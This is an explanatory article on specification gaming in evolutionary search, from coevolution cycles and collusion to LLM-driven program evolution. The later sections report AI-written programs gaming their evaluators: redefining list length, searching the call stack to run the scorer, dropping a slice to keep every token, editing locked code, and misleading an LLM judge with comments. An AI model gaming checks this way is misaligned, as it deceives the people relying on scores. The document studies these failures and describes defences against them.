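In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock and scissors beat paper, but rock beats scissors. A population in which each new strategy defeats the last can therefore end up where it started. Watson and Pollack produced such cycles with a simple rule. Each player is a list of numbers, and a contest compares two players only at the position where their numbers are closest. The player with the larger number there wins.

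As an invented example, suppose each player has two numbers and the experimenter wants a high total. A match compares only the pair of numbers that are closer together, and the higher one wins. The player (8, 8), with a total of 16, loses to (5, 9), with a total of 14, because 9 beats 8. That player loses to (6, 6), with a total of 12, because 6 beats 5. In each of the next two steps, the new player again beats the previous one but has a lower total.

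| Newcomer | Player it beats | Deciding comparison | Newcomer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 9) | (8, 8) | 9 against 8 | 14 |
| (6, 6) | (5, 9) | 6 against 5 | 12 |
| (3, 7) | (6, 6) | 7 against 6 | 10 |
| (4, 4) | (3, 7) | 4 against 3 | 8 |

Every newcomer beats the player before it, yet the total falls by half. The circle closes because (8, 8) easily beats (4, 4).

Noble stresses that this decline in quality is not just drift. Under the rule, the player (7, 10) loses to (8, 8) because the first numbers are closer, so the contest is decided by 7 against 8. If the player's first number falls from 7 to 5, the second numbers become closer, and it wins by 10 to 8. Selection thus rewards a player for lowering the number on which it is already behind, since the contest then moves to its stronger number.

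Cycles also occur in less artificial games. *Coevolution* (Blair, 2018) describes a cycle of three strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In its version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. The cycle starts with a population of tit-for-tat players, who cooperate first and then copy their opponent's last move. Players who always cooperate do equally well in this population and can spread by chance. Players who always defect can then exploit the cooperators for 5 points a round. Once defectors have taken over, they earn only 1 point a round from each other, so a small group of tit-for-tat players can return because they earn 3 points a round among themselves.

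In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed detecting such cycles by having the best player of each generation play the best of every earlier one. If the population is improving, its best players should beat older ancestors more easily than recent ones. In a cycle, they beat ancestors of some ages and lose to others, which produces diagonal bands when the results are plotted. Cartlidge found these plots useful but sometimes ambiguous, and recommends using them alongside other methods.

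### Specialists and truces

In another of Watson and Pollack's games, each player has ten numbers, and the winner is the player with the higher number in the position where the two differ most. Suppose each number runs from 0 to 10. A generalist with 6 in every position totals 60. A specialist with one 10 and nine 3s totals only 37, but it wins because it is 4 ahead in its best position and only 3 behind in the others. A player with ten 10s would never lose, but a population that improves evenly from 6 towards 10 can lose to specialists on the way. Noble reports that the populations specialised in a few numbers at a time and that no true generalists evolved.

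Cartlidge gives the example of tennis players who evolve against opponents with slow reactions. Hitting the ball harder wins points, so power may keep increasing while accuracy, agility and stamina are neglected. The resulting players would be vulnerable to a good all-rounder.

Two populations can also settle at a level where neither has any pressure to improve. Researchers call this a mediocre stable state, and Cartlidge cites Ficici and Pollack (1998) among the early descriptions of it. He gives the example of two populations of chess players who alternate colours. If everyone deliberately loses when playing Black, everyone wins half their games, which is as well as equally matched experts could expect to do.

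This truce looks fragile. A player who wins as White and also tries to win as Black would score more than half, so selection should favour it. The truce could last if other players recognised such a player and tried to beat it even as Black, or if players had become so bad at playing Black that no small mutation would let them win. Cartlidge mentions a real truce in the trenches of the First World War, where both sides fired their artillery at predictable times, but not at mealtimes. It ended only when officers rotated the troops and ordered raids.

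In his other example, where no player loses on purpose, one population generates coin tosses and another predicts them. Ideally, the generators are random and each predictor guesses heads half the time. But if half the predictors always guess heads and the other half always guess tails, each still gets 50% right against random tosses, so the average score doesn't distinguish them from good predictors. These specialists are brittle, because an opponent that always produces heads would beat every tails specialist on every toss.

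### Which of these failures are gaming?

Over-specialisation is specification gaming if the experimenter wanted a good all-round player and got a power hitter that wins only because its current opponents react slowly. The five-in-a-row network that exhausted its rivals' memory also won by exploiting a weakness in its particular opponents. But if the experimenter only wants to beat a particular set of opponents, as Lenat did in his war-game tournament, specialising against them is a good solution.

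Collusion also counts as specification gaming, but the exploit depends on how candidates play each other. A chess player that loses on purpose as Black gets an undeserved 50% only if its opponents do the same. An auditor who tested it alone against a competent player would see that it plays badly but could miss how it got its score. The auditor would have to examine both populations to count this kind of exploit.

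Disengagement is a loss of information about which individuals are better. The parasites in Cartlidge and Bullock's experiment got perfect scores while their quality fell, but selection was not favouring the worse ones, because better and worse parasites scored the same.

Cycling is also closer to a search failure than to specification gaming. Each win is legitimate, as when paper beats rock, but the population loses the ability to beat strategies it no longer meets. The game that compares players on their closest numbers is a mixed case, because a player that lowers its weaker number to shift the contest to another number is exploiting a loophole in the contest rule. The cycle results from many such moves.

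Tom Ray's Tierra is a computer world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. It has no fitness function to game, because no score decides which programs reproduce. *Evolving Parallel Computation* describes typical runs that began with an ancestor 80 bytes long. Much smaller parasites soon appeared and reproduced by running the copying code of neighbouring programs. Programs that could copy themselves without help eventually shrank to as few as 22 bytes.

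Ray had not specified that a program must carry its own copying code, so the parasites broke no rule by using other programs' code, even though it looks like cheating. They succeeded at leaving copies, which was the only thing that counted in Tierra. Shrinking also helped programs leave more copies. Copying time is proportional to length, so when all programs get about the same processor time, a 22-byte program can copy itself about 3.6 times as fast as an 80-byte one. Unlike Ofria's digital organisms, which also copied themselves, Tierra's programs had no limit on replication rates to get around.

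### Remembering old opponents

The most direct remedy for cycling is to keep testing candidates against opponents from the past. When Sims evolved creatures that competed with one another, he tested each one against the best creature of the previous generation. Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew's hall of fame stores the best player of every generation and tests new players against a sample of these champions as well as current opponents.

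In the circle of number pairs, (4, 4) scores well when tested only against (3, 7). Against a hall of fame containing all four earlier players, it wins one contest and loses three. Cartlidge reports that Rosin and Belew's method improved results in several domains. However, the extra contests take time, and the hall keeps growing. After 1,000 generations it holds 1,000 champions, and if the experimenter draws opponents uniformly from these and 50 current players, fewer than 5% of the opponents are still evolving. The test is then almost fixed, so the population can again get stuck, as Hillis's did before he added parasites.

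Pareto coevolution preserves useful skills by treating each opponent as a separate objective. One player dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. The algorithm keeps every player that no other player dominates. So a specialist that beats ten opponents can't displace a player that beats only three if one of those three defeats the specialist.

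Noble and Watson applied Pareto coevolution to Texas Hold'em poker in 2001. A poker strategy's success depends heavily on its opponents. Noble reports that their Pareto algorithm outperformed a standard coevolutionary one. One strategy it evolved never bluffed. Before the shared cards were dealt, this strategy bet as much as possible with an ace or a pair and folded every other hand.

But keeping every undominated player does not identify the best one. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy beats an opponent that the others don't, so the algorithm keeps all three. Cartlidge adds that finding the undominated players takes a lot of computation, and that the set may grow large and hardly change. Comparing every pair in a population of 100 takes 4,950 contests per generation, whereas giving each player five opponents takes about 500.

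### Rewarding parasites that sometimes lose

Remembering old opponents does not by itself prevent disengagement, where one side gets too far ahead of the other, so this problem needs a different remedy. Juillé and Pollack (1998), in *Coevolutionary Learning*, encountered it with cellular automata, which are rows of simple cells that update according to their neighbours' states. The task was to determine whether a string of 0s and 1s contained more 1s than 0s. The hardest strings have almost equal numbers of each, so coevolving tests tend to become too hard for any rule to learn from. Juillé and Pollack used knowledge of the task to limit the tests' difficulty and greatly improved on the best known results, but that knowledge does not transfer to other tasks.

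Ficici and Pollack's remedy, also from 1998, was to add a third population. As Cartlidge describes it, tests earned points for being hard for one population of hosts and easy for another, "friendly" one. A test that no host could pass was therefore no longer ideal. The method works only if a test can be hard for one group and easy for the other.

Cartlidge and Bullock's more general method is to reduce the parasites' virulence, which means rewarding them less for winning every contest. They set a parasite's fitness to

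fitness = 2*x*/λ − *x*²/λ²

Here *x* is the parasite's number of wins divided by that of the best parasite in the same generation, and λ sets the virulence. When λ is 1, winning more always raises fitness. When λ is 0.75, a parasite that wins three-quarters as often as the best one gets the highest fitness, 1. The best parasite gets 0.89, the same as one that wins half as often. Parasites that sometimes lose are useful because they show which hosts are better.

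Cartlidge and Bullock tested the method by repeating the run with the long disengagement, using the same random numbers but reducing λ to 0.75 at generation 250. The populations stayed engaged. In a run with reduced virulence from the start, they never disengaged, and both reached a consistently high level. These were typical runs on an artificial task, chosen for illustration, but *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) also found that reduced virulence could help with sorting networks.

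The method prevents disengagement better than it reverses it, because once every parasite beats every host, *x* is 1 for every parasite and the formula gives them all the same fitness. If λ is too low, the populations stay closely matched but stagnate below the best quality. Cartlidge and Bullock note that setting λ below 0.5 would encourage hosts and parasites to cooperate, so correcting too strongly for disengagement could lead to collusion.

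The right virulence setting also varies between tasks and during a run. Cartlidge and Ait-Boudaoud (2011), in *Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization*, therefore used machine learning to adjust it continuously. They found this more efficient on sorting networks and maze navigation than either fixed reduced virulence or a method based on a Pareto archive.

### What do more generations do?

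More generations helped Hillis because his parasites kept finding weaknesses and he could check the networks against every possible list. But more generations can also make specialisation worse. If hitting harder keeps winning tennis matches, power may increase until the players reach some physical limit, and the gap between their scores and their all-round ability will grow with it. Wagner, Zaman and colleagues point out in *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013), however, that coevolution between predators and prey need not make their traits ever more extreme.

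Extra generations may change nothing if the populations are in a mediocre stable state. After disengagement, quality can fall over the extra generations towards the level that mutation alone would produce, and the populations then have more chances to re-engage.

A cycle can repeat indefinitely without getting more severe. Suppose a population cycles through the five number pairs from (8, 8) to (4, 4) and back, spending ten generations on each. It completes one lap in 50 generations and a hundred in 5,000, but the lowest total is 8 in both cases. An experimenter who stops at a random moment has a one-in-five chance of ending with (4, 4), however many laps the population has completed.

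The measured exploit rate then depends on when the experimenter checks. If (4, 4) counts as an exploit, runs that start from (8, 8) never reach it within ten generations but always reach it within 50. The share of runs in which the exploit ever appeared would rise from zero to 100% as the budget grew. If runs stopped at random points in later laps and the experimenter counted only those that ended at (4, 4), the rate would be about 20% at any budget.

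## Do larger populations, diversity and novelty search find more loopholes?

An experimenter with 100,000 evaluations can use them on 100 candidates for 1,000 generations, on 10,000 candidates for ten generations, or on many short runs instead of one long one. The algorithm can also select for variety, either alongside a high score or instead of it. These choices don't change the total number of evaluations, but they affect which exploits a search can reach and how far an exploit spreads.

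### Population size

Selection pressure is the advantage that an algorithm gives to high scorers. With Feldt's five-entrant tournaments, the best of 1,000 candidates became a parent about five times per generation, but with two entrants it would become one only about twice. Random drift is the effect of luck on which candidates become parents. A candidate that wins two tournaments on average will win none about 14% of the time, so weak selection sometimes loses even a valuable mutation. Premature convergence occurs when relatives of one fairly good candidate fill the population before the search has tried much else, as happened to Hillis's sorting networks. Mutation then produces only designs similar to those already in the population.

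Population size hardly affects the discovery of an exploit that lies one mutation away from most of the population. If one offspring in 100,000 has that mutation, 100,000 evaluations will produce it at least once 63% of the time, whether they are divided into a few large generations or many small ones. A large population is more likely to find an exploit that looks nothing like the first good candidates. If one random genotype in 10,000 is an exploit, a first generation of 100 contains one about 1% of the time, and a first generation of 10,000 contains one 63% of the time. The small population may converge on something else and never find the exploit.

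But a small population gets more generations from the same budget, which favours exploits that take several steps. Suppose an exploit needs two mutations, and the first occurs in one offspring in 500 and doesn't affect the score. Whatever the population size, an average of about 2% of candidates carry the first mutation after ten generations and 86% after 1,000, so the population of 100 has far more chances to add the second. Exploits that require skill, like the blinking bug in Q\*bert, also take time, and ten generations might be too few.

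A large population can also preserve legitimate solutions alongside an exploit, but only briefly. If the exploit always wins and its copies stay intact, five-entrant tournaments spread it to 99% of a population of 100 in four generations and 99% of a population of 10,000 in seven. With two entrants, this takes nine and sixteen generations. Dividing the population into islands that only occasionally exchange candidates protects legitimate solutions better, because an exploit can't leave its island until the next exchange. OpenEvolve, one of the search methods tested in *Evolution or Illusion*, uses islands.

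These effects are plausible, but no experiment seems to have counted exploits at several population sizes while holding the number of evaluations fixed, not even the Atari experiment that varied the number of parents.

### Many short runs or a few long ones?

Researchers have given more attention to how best to divide a budget between runs. *Evolution or Illusion* tested three methods, OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and EvoX, on five tasks. Each method had 40 runs of 200 iterations on each task, and a language model proposed one new program per iteration. The paper used these runs to calculate the expected best score from any smaller number of runs, stopped at any earlier iteration.

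The best way to divide the budget between more runs and longer runs varied widely. On a task about scheduling the work of computers that serve language models, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. The ranking of the methods also depended on the number of runs. On a task about sending data cheaply between computers, EvoX had the lowest expected score of the three methods with one run and the highest with forty.

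These results concern scores, not exploits. The exception is the transaction benchmark, which two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs gamed by skipping nearly all the work. If an experimenter picks *k* of those 40 runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the two is

1 − (40 − *k*)(39 − *k*) / 1,560

The chance that at least one run finds the exploit is 5% for one run, 15% for three, 44% for ten and 76% for twenty. The exploit rate per run is 5% in every case. A researcher who makes only one or three runs, as is usual in this field, will probably miss the exploit.

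Longer runs seem to have added little. AdaEvolve reached its highest expected score on this task after 40 iterations, and that score came from the exploit, which suggests that both runs that found the exploit had done so by then. If so, with a total of 1,600 iterations, running all 40 runs for 40 iterations each would be certain to find the exploit, while running eight of them for 200 iterations each would find it only 36% of the time. Fewer, longer runs would do better if the exploit appeared only after long preparation, like the treasure room curse in Montezuma's Revenge.

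AdaEvolve may have ranked first only because of its two exploiting runs. Its average score per run was 4,766, ahead of EvoX at 4,255 and OpenEvolve at 4,229. If both exploiting runs scored about 21,277, as the higher-scoring one did, AdaEvolve's other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which would put it last.

### When every run finds the same exploit

Extra runs are less useful if they keep finding the same solutions. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning instead of evolution to look for weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalkeeper of an ice hockey game, NHL 26. An artificial player earned rewards for scoring and had the same controls as a human. Twenty independent runs, each from a different random start, produced only two ways of scoring. Nine runs ended with a snapshot from the left of the goal and eleven with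 a backhand shot from the right.

Fuchs and colleagues, who work for the game's publisher, Electronic Arts, then made each run depend on the earlier ones. After each run, they stopped rewarding goals scored with the same type of shot from within two metres of that run's average shot position. Ten successive runs now produced ten different strategies. When they first showed the results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found.

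The budgets in this comparison were not exactly equal. The ten linked runs took 14 hours, while the independent runs took between 16 minutes and two and a half hours each. But the independent runs had twice as many attempts and found a fifth as many strategies, so the diversity rule very probably explains why the linked runs found more. Its benefit declined as the good strategies ran out. In a longer series, all of the first ten runs scored on at least 10% of attempts, but only three of the last eleven did.

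The diversity rule also had loopholes. At first, the program recorded a strategy only when the player shot. Some players learned to score without shooting, so the program did not stop later runs from repeating those goals. Another player used two shooting positions, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots were more than two metres from the average position, so later runs could still earn rewards for copying them.

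### Selecting for novelty alone

Novelty search goes further and drops the goal altogether. According to Lehman and colleagues, the idea came from an accident on Picbreeder, a website where users evolve pictures by choosing which ones to breed. Kenneth Stanley was breeding variations on an alien face when he noticed that its eyes had moved down and looked like wheels. He soon had a picture of a car, which he had not set out to make. He and Joel Lehman developed this into an algorithm that selects the candidates whose behaviour differs most from behaviour already found in the search.

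The experimenter first describes each candidate's behaviour with a few numbers, such as the position where a robot ends up. The novelty score is the mean distance to the *k* nearest neighbours in this behaviour space:

novelty = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) / *k*

Here *d*₁ is the distance to the most similar behaviour, *d*₂ the distance to the next, and so on. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier behaviours that were novel when they appeared. If a robot's three nearest neighbours ended up 1, 2 and 3 metres away, its novelty is 2.

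Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search in mazes where heading straight for the exit leads into a dead end. In their 2011 results, novelty search solved the harder maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 for selection for getting close to the exit and 4 for random selection. The robots that entered dead ends really did get closer to the exit, so they were not gaming the score, but selection kept them there. Maze results may not generalise far. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018) notes that most earlier studies of novelty search in mazes used at most four specially designed mazes, though one compared it with goal-directed search in 360 maze-like environments.

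A search that visits more kinds of behaviour should run into more bugs. Suppose a collision error lets a robot pass through the outer wall and stop 50 metres from the nearest robot inside. If selection rewards closeness to the exit, this robot scores badly and leaves no offspring, so the experimenter may never learn of the error. Novelty search instead rewards distance from other robots, so it gives this one a score of about 50, compared with perhaps 2 for an ordinary robot, and breeds from it at once.

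The reward fades as other robots escape and the area outside fills up. But if that area has no boundary, each generation can travel a little further, and the search may use most of its evaluations exploring an empty plain. The same could happen in a simulator that lets numbers grow without limit. Novelty search can therefore be gamed in its own way, by candidates whose behaviour counts as new but would not interest any experimenter.

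Novelty search removes the reward for faking success. Krcah's static towers spread because height counted as jumping. Under novelty search, a second tower of the same height would score almost nothing. If the experimenter described behaviour by the program's output, GenProg's programs that returned an empty list would also stop scoring as novel once a few existed.

Most experimenters still want a solution at the end, so they need a test to select one from everything the search has produced. If that test checks only whether a list is in order, an empty list will pass. Novelty search would keep this exploit from taking over the population, but the test could still select it if the archive held even one copy.

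### MAP-Elites and its two robots

MAP-Elites selects for both high scores and diverse behaviour. The experimenter chooses a few measures of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid. The algorithm copies and mutates candidates from the grid, evaluates the offspring, and finds the cell that matches each one's behaviour. An offspring takes its cell if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the candidate already there. Candidates compete only with others that behave similarly, so a low-scoring candidate can survive if its behaviour is unusual.

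The six-legged robot that walked on its elbows shows how this produces solutions that an ordinary search would miss. Its gait survived because it was in a separate cell for gaits in which no foot touched the ground. A search for only the fastest gait would have favored it only if it was faster than normal walking.

The elbow walk is a valid solution, although Lehman and colleagues report a detail of the scoring that might look like a loophole. The score ignored the first few tenths of a second of each simulation, so the robot could flip onto its back without any foot contact counting against it. Antoine Cully's team, which ran the experiment, ignored that period in order to measure the steady gait, and in the steady gait the feet did stay in the air.

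The other robot was an arm with a gripper, next to a table with a small box on it. Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find ways to move the box to as many places as possible. They then disabled the gripper so it could not open or close. They expected the arm to push the box around clumsily, but it learned to hit the box in a way that forced the fingers apart and left the box wedged between them. The arm could then carry the box to many positions.

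Whether this was an exploit depends on why the experimenters disabled the gripper. Forcing it open was a valid and clever solution if they only wanted the box to reach many places, but an exploit if they wanted to learn what an arm can do without grasping, because nothing in the evaluation prevented an outside force from moving the fingers. Lehman and colleagues say the solution undermined the experimenters' intent, which would make it an exploit, and they list it among the cases in which evolution exposed a fault.

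In an older case with a different robot arm, a fault made the task harder instead of providing an exploit. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved networks to move an arm to a target, and the search took five times as long as before because a change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. The networks still learned to reach the target by turning the elbow slowly away from it and then whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round.

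The grid can confine an exploit to one cell. In a 50 by 50 grid, a candidate with an enormous false score displaces only the occupant of its own cell. If the algorithm chooses parents uniformly at random from a full grid, the exploit has a 1 in 2,500 chance of being chosen each time, however high its score. The experimenter can delete it and keep the other 2,499 candidates.

This works only if the exploit produces one kind of behaviour. Suppose a simulator bug gives free energy to any robot that twitches, and the grid sorts robots by how often each foot touches the ground. Robots may be able to twitch with many different patterns of foot contact, so the exploit can spread across most of the grid. The grid also keeps exploits that an ordinary search would discard for higher scorers. MAP-Elites might therefore find more kinds of exploit than an ordinary search, with each taking up a smaller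 share of the population.

### Searching for bugs on purpose

Game companies have good reason to compare search methods by the number of bugs they find. *Wuji* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2019) combined evolution with reinforcement learning to test online combat games. It selected players both for making progress in the game and for exploring new situations, because some bugs appear only after a player completes difficult tasks. It found three previously unknown bugs in commercial games, which the developers confirmed.

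In *GBGallery*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) later compared Wuji with four other methods. They took 76 real bugs from the records of five NetEase games and put them back into the games. Each method had 12 hours per game, and they repeated each test five times. DQN and A2C are reinforcement learning methods, and the curiosity bonus is an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| Method | Bugs found | Game situations covered |
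|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 15.0% | 42.9% |
| A2C | 16.6% | 41.7% |
| DQN | 18.7% | 44.6% |
| A2C with curiosity bonus | 22.6% | 51.6% |
| Wuji | 23.2% | 49.6% |

The comparison between the two versions of A2C is the most informative, because they differ mainly in the curiosity bonus. The bonus raised the average number of bugs found from about 13 to about 17. Wuji did hardly better than A2C with curiosity, so the results don't show that evolution adds anything to a reward for exploring. The methods also had the same number of hours, but may have made different numbers of moves in that time.

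Random play found some bugs that every other method missed. In a tower defence game, the displayed attack strength should have fallen to zero when a player had no towers left, but it stayed at 10. A player could see this only by destroying all its own towers, which lost points, so the methods that sought rewards avoided it. A bug like this is not an exploit, because triggering it lowers the score. Together, the five methods missed 36 of the 76 bugs.

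*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) compared four methods of finding starting situations in which a trained controller would fail, for example by crashing a lunar lander. MAP-Elites, novelty search, random testing and MDPFuzz, a specialised testing program, each ran 5,000 tests, and the researchers repeated everything with ten random starts. The table gives the number of distinct faults relative to random testing.

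| Method | Walking robot | Lunar lander | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 30% more | up to 206% more | up to 12% more |
| Novelty search | 56% more | up to 152% more | 23% fewer |
| MDPFuzz | 17% more | about the same | 27% fewer |

MAP-Elites, guided by a score that favoured situations where the controller earned little reward, beat random testing on all three tasks. Novelty search had no such score and was less reliable. Its results also depended heavily on how behaviour was described. When Mazouni and colleagues tried four descriptions for the walking robot, it found up to 90% more faults than random testing with one and about 20% fewer with another. Searching for new behaviour finds more faults only if the faults coincide with differences that the description captures.

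Adding diversity to a search for failures gave a similar benefit in *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025). A testing program with several objectives found up to 83% more unique failures than its predecessor in a self-driving car controller, and up to 40% more in a parking controller.

In experiments on deliberate testing, therefore, diversity usually uncovered more distinct faults for a similar effort. These experiments did not measure how often a search gets a high score by gaming. Most counted crashes, display errors and controller failures, few of which would help a candidate score well. The hockey experiment comes closest, because its players had to score goals, but human testers had to decide which strategies were exploits. No comparable experiment appears to have run an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, novelty search and MAP-Elites on the same flawed task and counted the runs that gamed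 it. An effect of diversity on that rate, like an effect of population size, is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

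## What changes when a language model writes the mutations?

Most of the searches described so far changed their candidates at random and relied on selection to keep the useful changes. In newer searches, a language model writes each change. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) credit FunSearch and AlphaEvolve with showing what this could do. FunSearch evolved single functions and in 2024 beat the best known results on a problem in combinatorics. In 2025, AlphaEvolve extended the method to whole codebases and improved on matrix multiplication methods that had stood for more than 50 years. OpenEvolve, one of the methods tried on the transaction benchmark, is an unofficial open-source version of AlphaEvolve.

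These systems share a basic cycle. The search keeps a store of programs and their scores. It picks a parent from the store, usually a high scorer, and puts the parent's code into a prompt with a description of the problem. The language model replies with an edit, the search applies it, and the evaluator runs and scores the new program. If the program does well enough, it joins the store and may become a parent. A run repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change during the run, so only the store improves.

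### Exploits in a single step

Blind mutation mostly finds exploits that are a few small changes away. A language model can write a whole block of working code at once, so the number of changes an exploit requires matters less than how likely the model is to write that block.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Each experiment needed a problem description, a simple starting program and a scoring function that AlphaEvolve could not edit. One mathematician reported that the system had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. The experiments used Python, in which a program can define a new type of object and set the number returned as its length. If the score were the number of points in a list, a program could return three points in an object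 whose length is set to a million, and the unedited scoring function would give it a score of a million.

Random changes would hardly ever produce such an exploit. If it needs one particular line of 50 characters, each drawn from the 95 on a keyboard, the chance of producing that line at random is about one in 10⁹⁹. Other wordings would also work, but they are a negligible share of all possible lines. Selection could not build the line gradually, because half of it would not raise the score and would probably crash the program.

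*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) describes a more elaborate case. In its Cloudcast task, Google's model Gemini 3.5 Flash had to write an algorithm for moving data cheaply between cloud providers. The score was 1/(1 + cost in dollars). One program searched Python's call stack, the record of functions that are waiting for other functions to finish. It looked for functions with names such as "sim", "eval" and "runner", which could lead it to the code that was scoring it. It then tried to run that code on its own candidate plans and return whichever scored best.

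The best genuine programs scored about 0.01, a cost of $99. Programs that gamed the task typically scored above 0.015, a cost of less than $66. The experimenters wanted an algorithm that worked from the information provided. A company moving real data would have no scorer for the program to use.

Dharna and colleagues argue that language models often give a search a richer set of tools for finding exploits. One might have hoped that the models would avoid obvious cheating, because their training text describes what people want from a program, but Dharna and colleagues think they have not. The same text includes a great deal of code and may include common scoring flaws, although these cases don't show where the ideas came from.

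In another of their cases, from 2022, OpenAI researchers trained a network on videos of people playing Minecraft and then improved it by reinforcement learning. It learned to click on a recipe and close the window too early, which made an item appear in its inventory without being crafted. The item was useless, but the reward code counted it. A version that had first trained only on the opening minutes of human games, when players craft basic tools properly, did not learn to do this. Human examples may therefore steer a search away from an exploit if they make the proper method easy enough to find.

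### A missing slice and an unlocked lock

Language models also produce exploits that blind mutation could have found. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to evolve eviction policies for saving memory in language models. A model reading a long prompt stores information about every token in a cache, and an eviction policy decides which tokens to drop. Each policy had to rate the tokens and return the positions of those worth keeping. Its score was the model's accuracy on a set of long-text tests after the other tokens were dropped. Dropping tokens usually lowers accuracy, so the score was meaningful only if every policy kept to its memory budget.

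One line of the starting program chose which tokens to keep. It used a library function to rearrange the list of all positions so that the *k* best-rated came last, then took those *k* with the slice `[-k:]`. In two of four runs, the model dropped the slice, so the policy returned every position. With a 4,096-token prompt and a target of discarding 83% of the cache, a valid policy would keep about 696 tokens, but these policies kept all 4,096. Both scored 95.6, the same as with no compression. When Poudel and colleagues restored the slice and retested both policies, this time discarding 88% of the cache, the policies scored 68.2 and 27.0.

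The exploit is to delete five characters. A blind mutation that deletes a random run of up to ten characters from a 2,000-character program would remove exactly those five about once in 20,000 tries. Finding the exploit therefore didn't require a language model or any knowledge of how the evaluator worked.

Poudel and colleagues then prepared a new starting program in which only the rating formula was supposed to change. They put the code that selected the tokens outside a pair of markers and added a comment explaining what the markers were for. In a run of 1,500 iterations, the best program at iteration 1073 scored 90.7, close to the 91.2 of the policy they had developed with much more guidance. At iteration 1264, a new program scored higher, at 95.6, but the model had rewritten the supposedly locked code and dropped the slice again. The search did not keep the good program from iteration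 1073.

OpenEvolve did not check whether an edit fell outside the markers, and its standard prompt contained no warning that any code was off limits, so the model did not bypass a restriction. After the earlier failures, the researchers had also written a check on the number of tokens, but it was evidently not active in this run, since it would have rejected the program. They launched three such runs and only this one finished, so we can infer little about how often this happens.

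### When the judge is also a model

Some searches use a language model to score or label the candidates, which creates a new opportunity for specification gaming. In ACES, a 2024 system by Pourcel and others, misleading comments in programs influenced the model that labelled those programs. In Rainbow Teaming, some of the evolved prompts caused the model that judged safety to make errors.

A comment does not affect what a program does, so it cannot change the score if the evaluator only runs the code. But when a language model scores a program by reading its code, the claims in a comment may affect the result. A candidate program can then raise its score without changing its behaviour, which was impossible for Sims's creatures or Thompson's circuits.

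### How one exploit fills the store

Selection favours a successful exploit here as in any evolutionary algorithm, and the populations can be very small. In the experiments by Ishibashi and colleagues, each of five islands held at most five programs. The search drew 70% of parents from the top fifth by score, which on a full island was a single program. Once stored, an exploit with the highest score would therefore be the parent of about 70% of a full island's new candidates. After every 50 candidates, each island copied its best programs to its neighbours in a ring, so the exploit could reach all five islands in two rounds.

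A language model can also spread an exploit to programs that don't descend from the one that first used it. The OpenEvolve prompts in these experiments contained the three highest-scoring programs and two others chosen for variety. Once a program with an exploit is among the top three, the exploit appears in the prompt even when the model is editing a parent without it, and the model can copy the idea into that parent's code.

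The examples in the prompt may also narrow the search. Sakarvadia and colleagues compared searches that fed earlier programs back to the model with repeated, independent requests to improve the same starting program. The searches with feedback generally produced less varied candidates, and variety fell as they went on. The researchers suspect that the examples reinforce one another. If an early high-scoring program is an exploit, later candidates may resemble it.

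OpenEvolve's archive, a form of MAP-Elites, might not limit the spread of an exploit. In the cache experiments, it sorted programs by code length and by how much their code differed from that of other programs. Policies with the same missing slice can differ in both, so one exploit could occupy many cells.

### Checking answers, set-ups and candidates

The easiest countermeasure is to validate the output before scoring it. Poudel and colleagues now require a policy that selects single tokens to return exactly as many positions as the budget allows, with no repeats and none out of range. A policy that fails this check is treated as invalid instead of just getting a low score. Similarly, a scoring function can guard against a redefined length by accepting only ordinary lists. To enforce the lock, Poudel and colleagues propose adding about ten lines of code that reject edits outside the markers,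 and a sentence in the prompt that explains the rule.

Another check rejects scores that are too good. Sakarvadia and colleagues discarded every Cloudcast program that scored above 0.015. This removes the exploits they had noticed, but it would also remove a real breakthrough, and it misses any exploit that scores 0.012. Ishibashi and colleagues had a firmer basis for their limit. Their task was to place 26 circles in a unit square without overlap so that the sum of the radii was as large as possible, and they excluded sums above 3. The circles' total area cannot exceed 1, so

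sum of radii ≤ √(26 × sum of squared radii) ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88

No valid arrangement can reach 3, so the limit never rejects a valid answer. But the best known sum is about 2.636, and an invalid program that reported 2.7 would still pass.

The AlphaEvolve team tried to catch loopholes before a run began. A critique agent examined each new experiment, using a prompt that described the patterns the team had learned to recognise. The mathematicians found this helpful, but exploits remained common. One said that often, when the search seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating". Bäuerle and colleagues did not measure how many exploits the critique prevented, and describe the evidence for their tools as limited. In practice, users ran a short experiment, checked the results, corrected the scoring and started again.

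Vesper, the system built by Ishibashi and colleagues, checks candidates during the run. A coding agent writes each candidate. This agent is a language model that can read files, run programs and correct its own errors. After the candidate is scored, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. A candidate judged to be an exploit cannot become a parent. The table shows the circle-packing results for two OpenAI models when the agents could not consult a record of past attempts. Each condition had two runs of 40 million tokens.

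| Model writing the candidates | Second agent | Candidates per run | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
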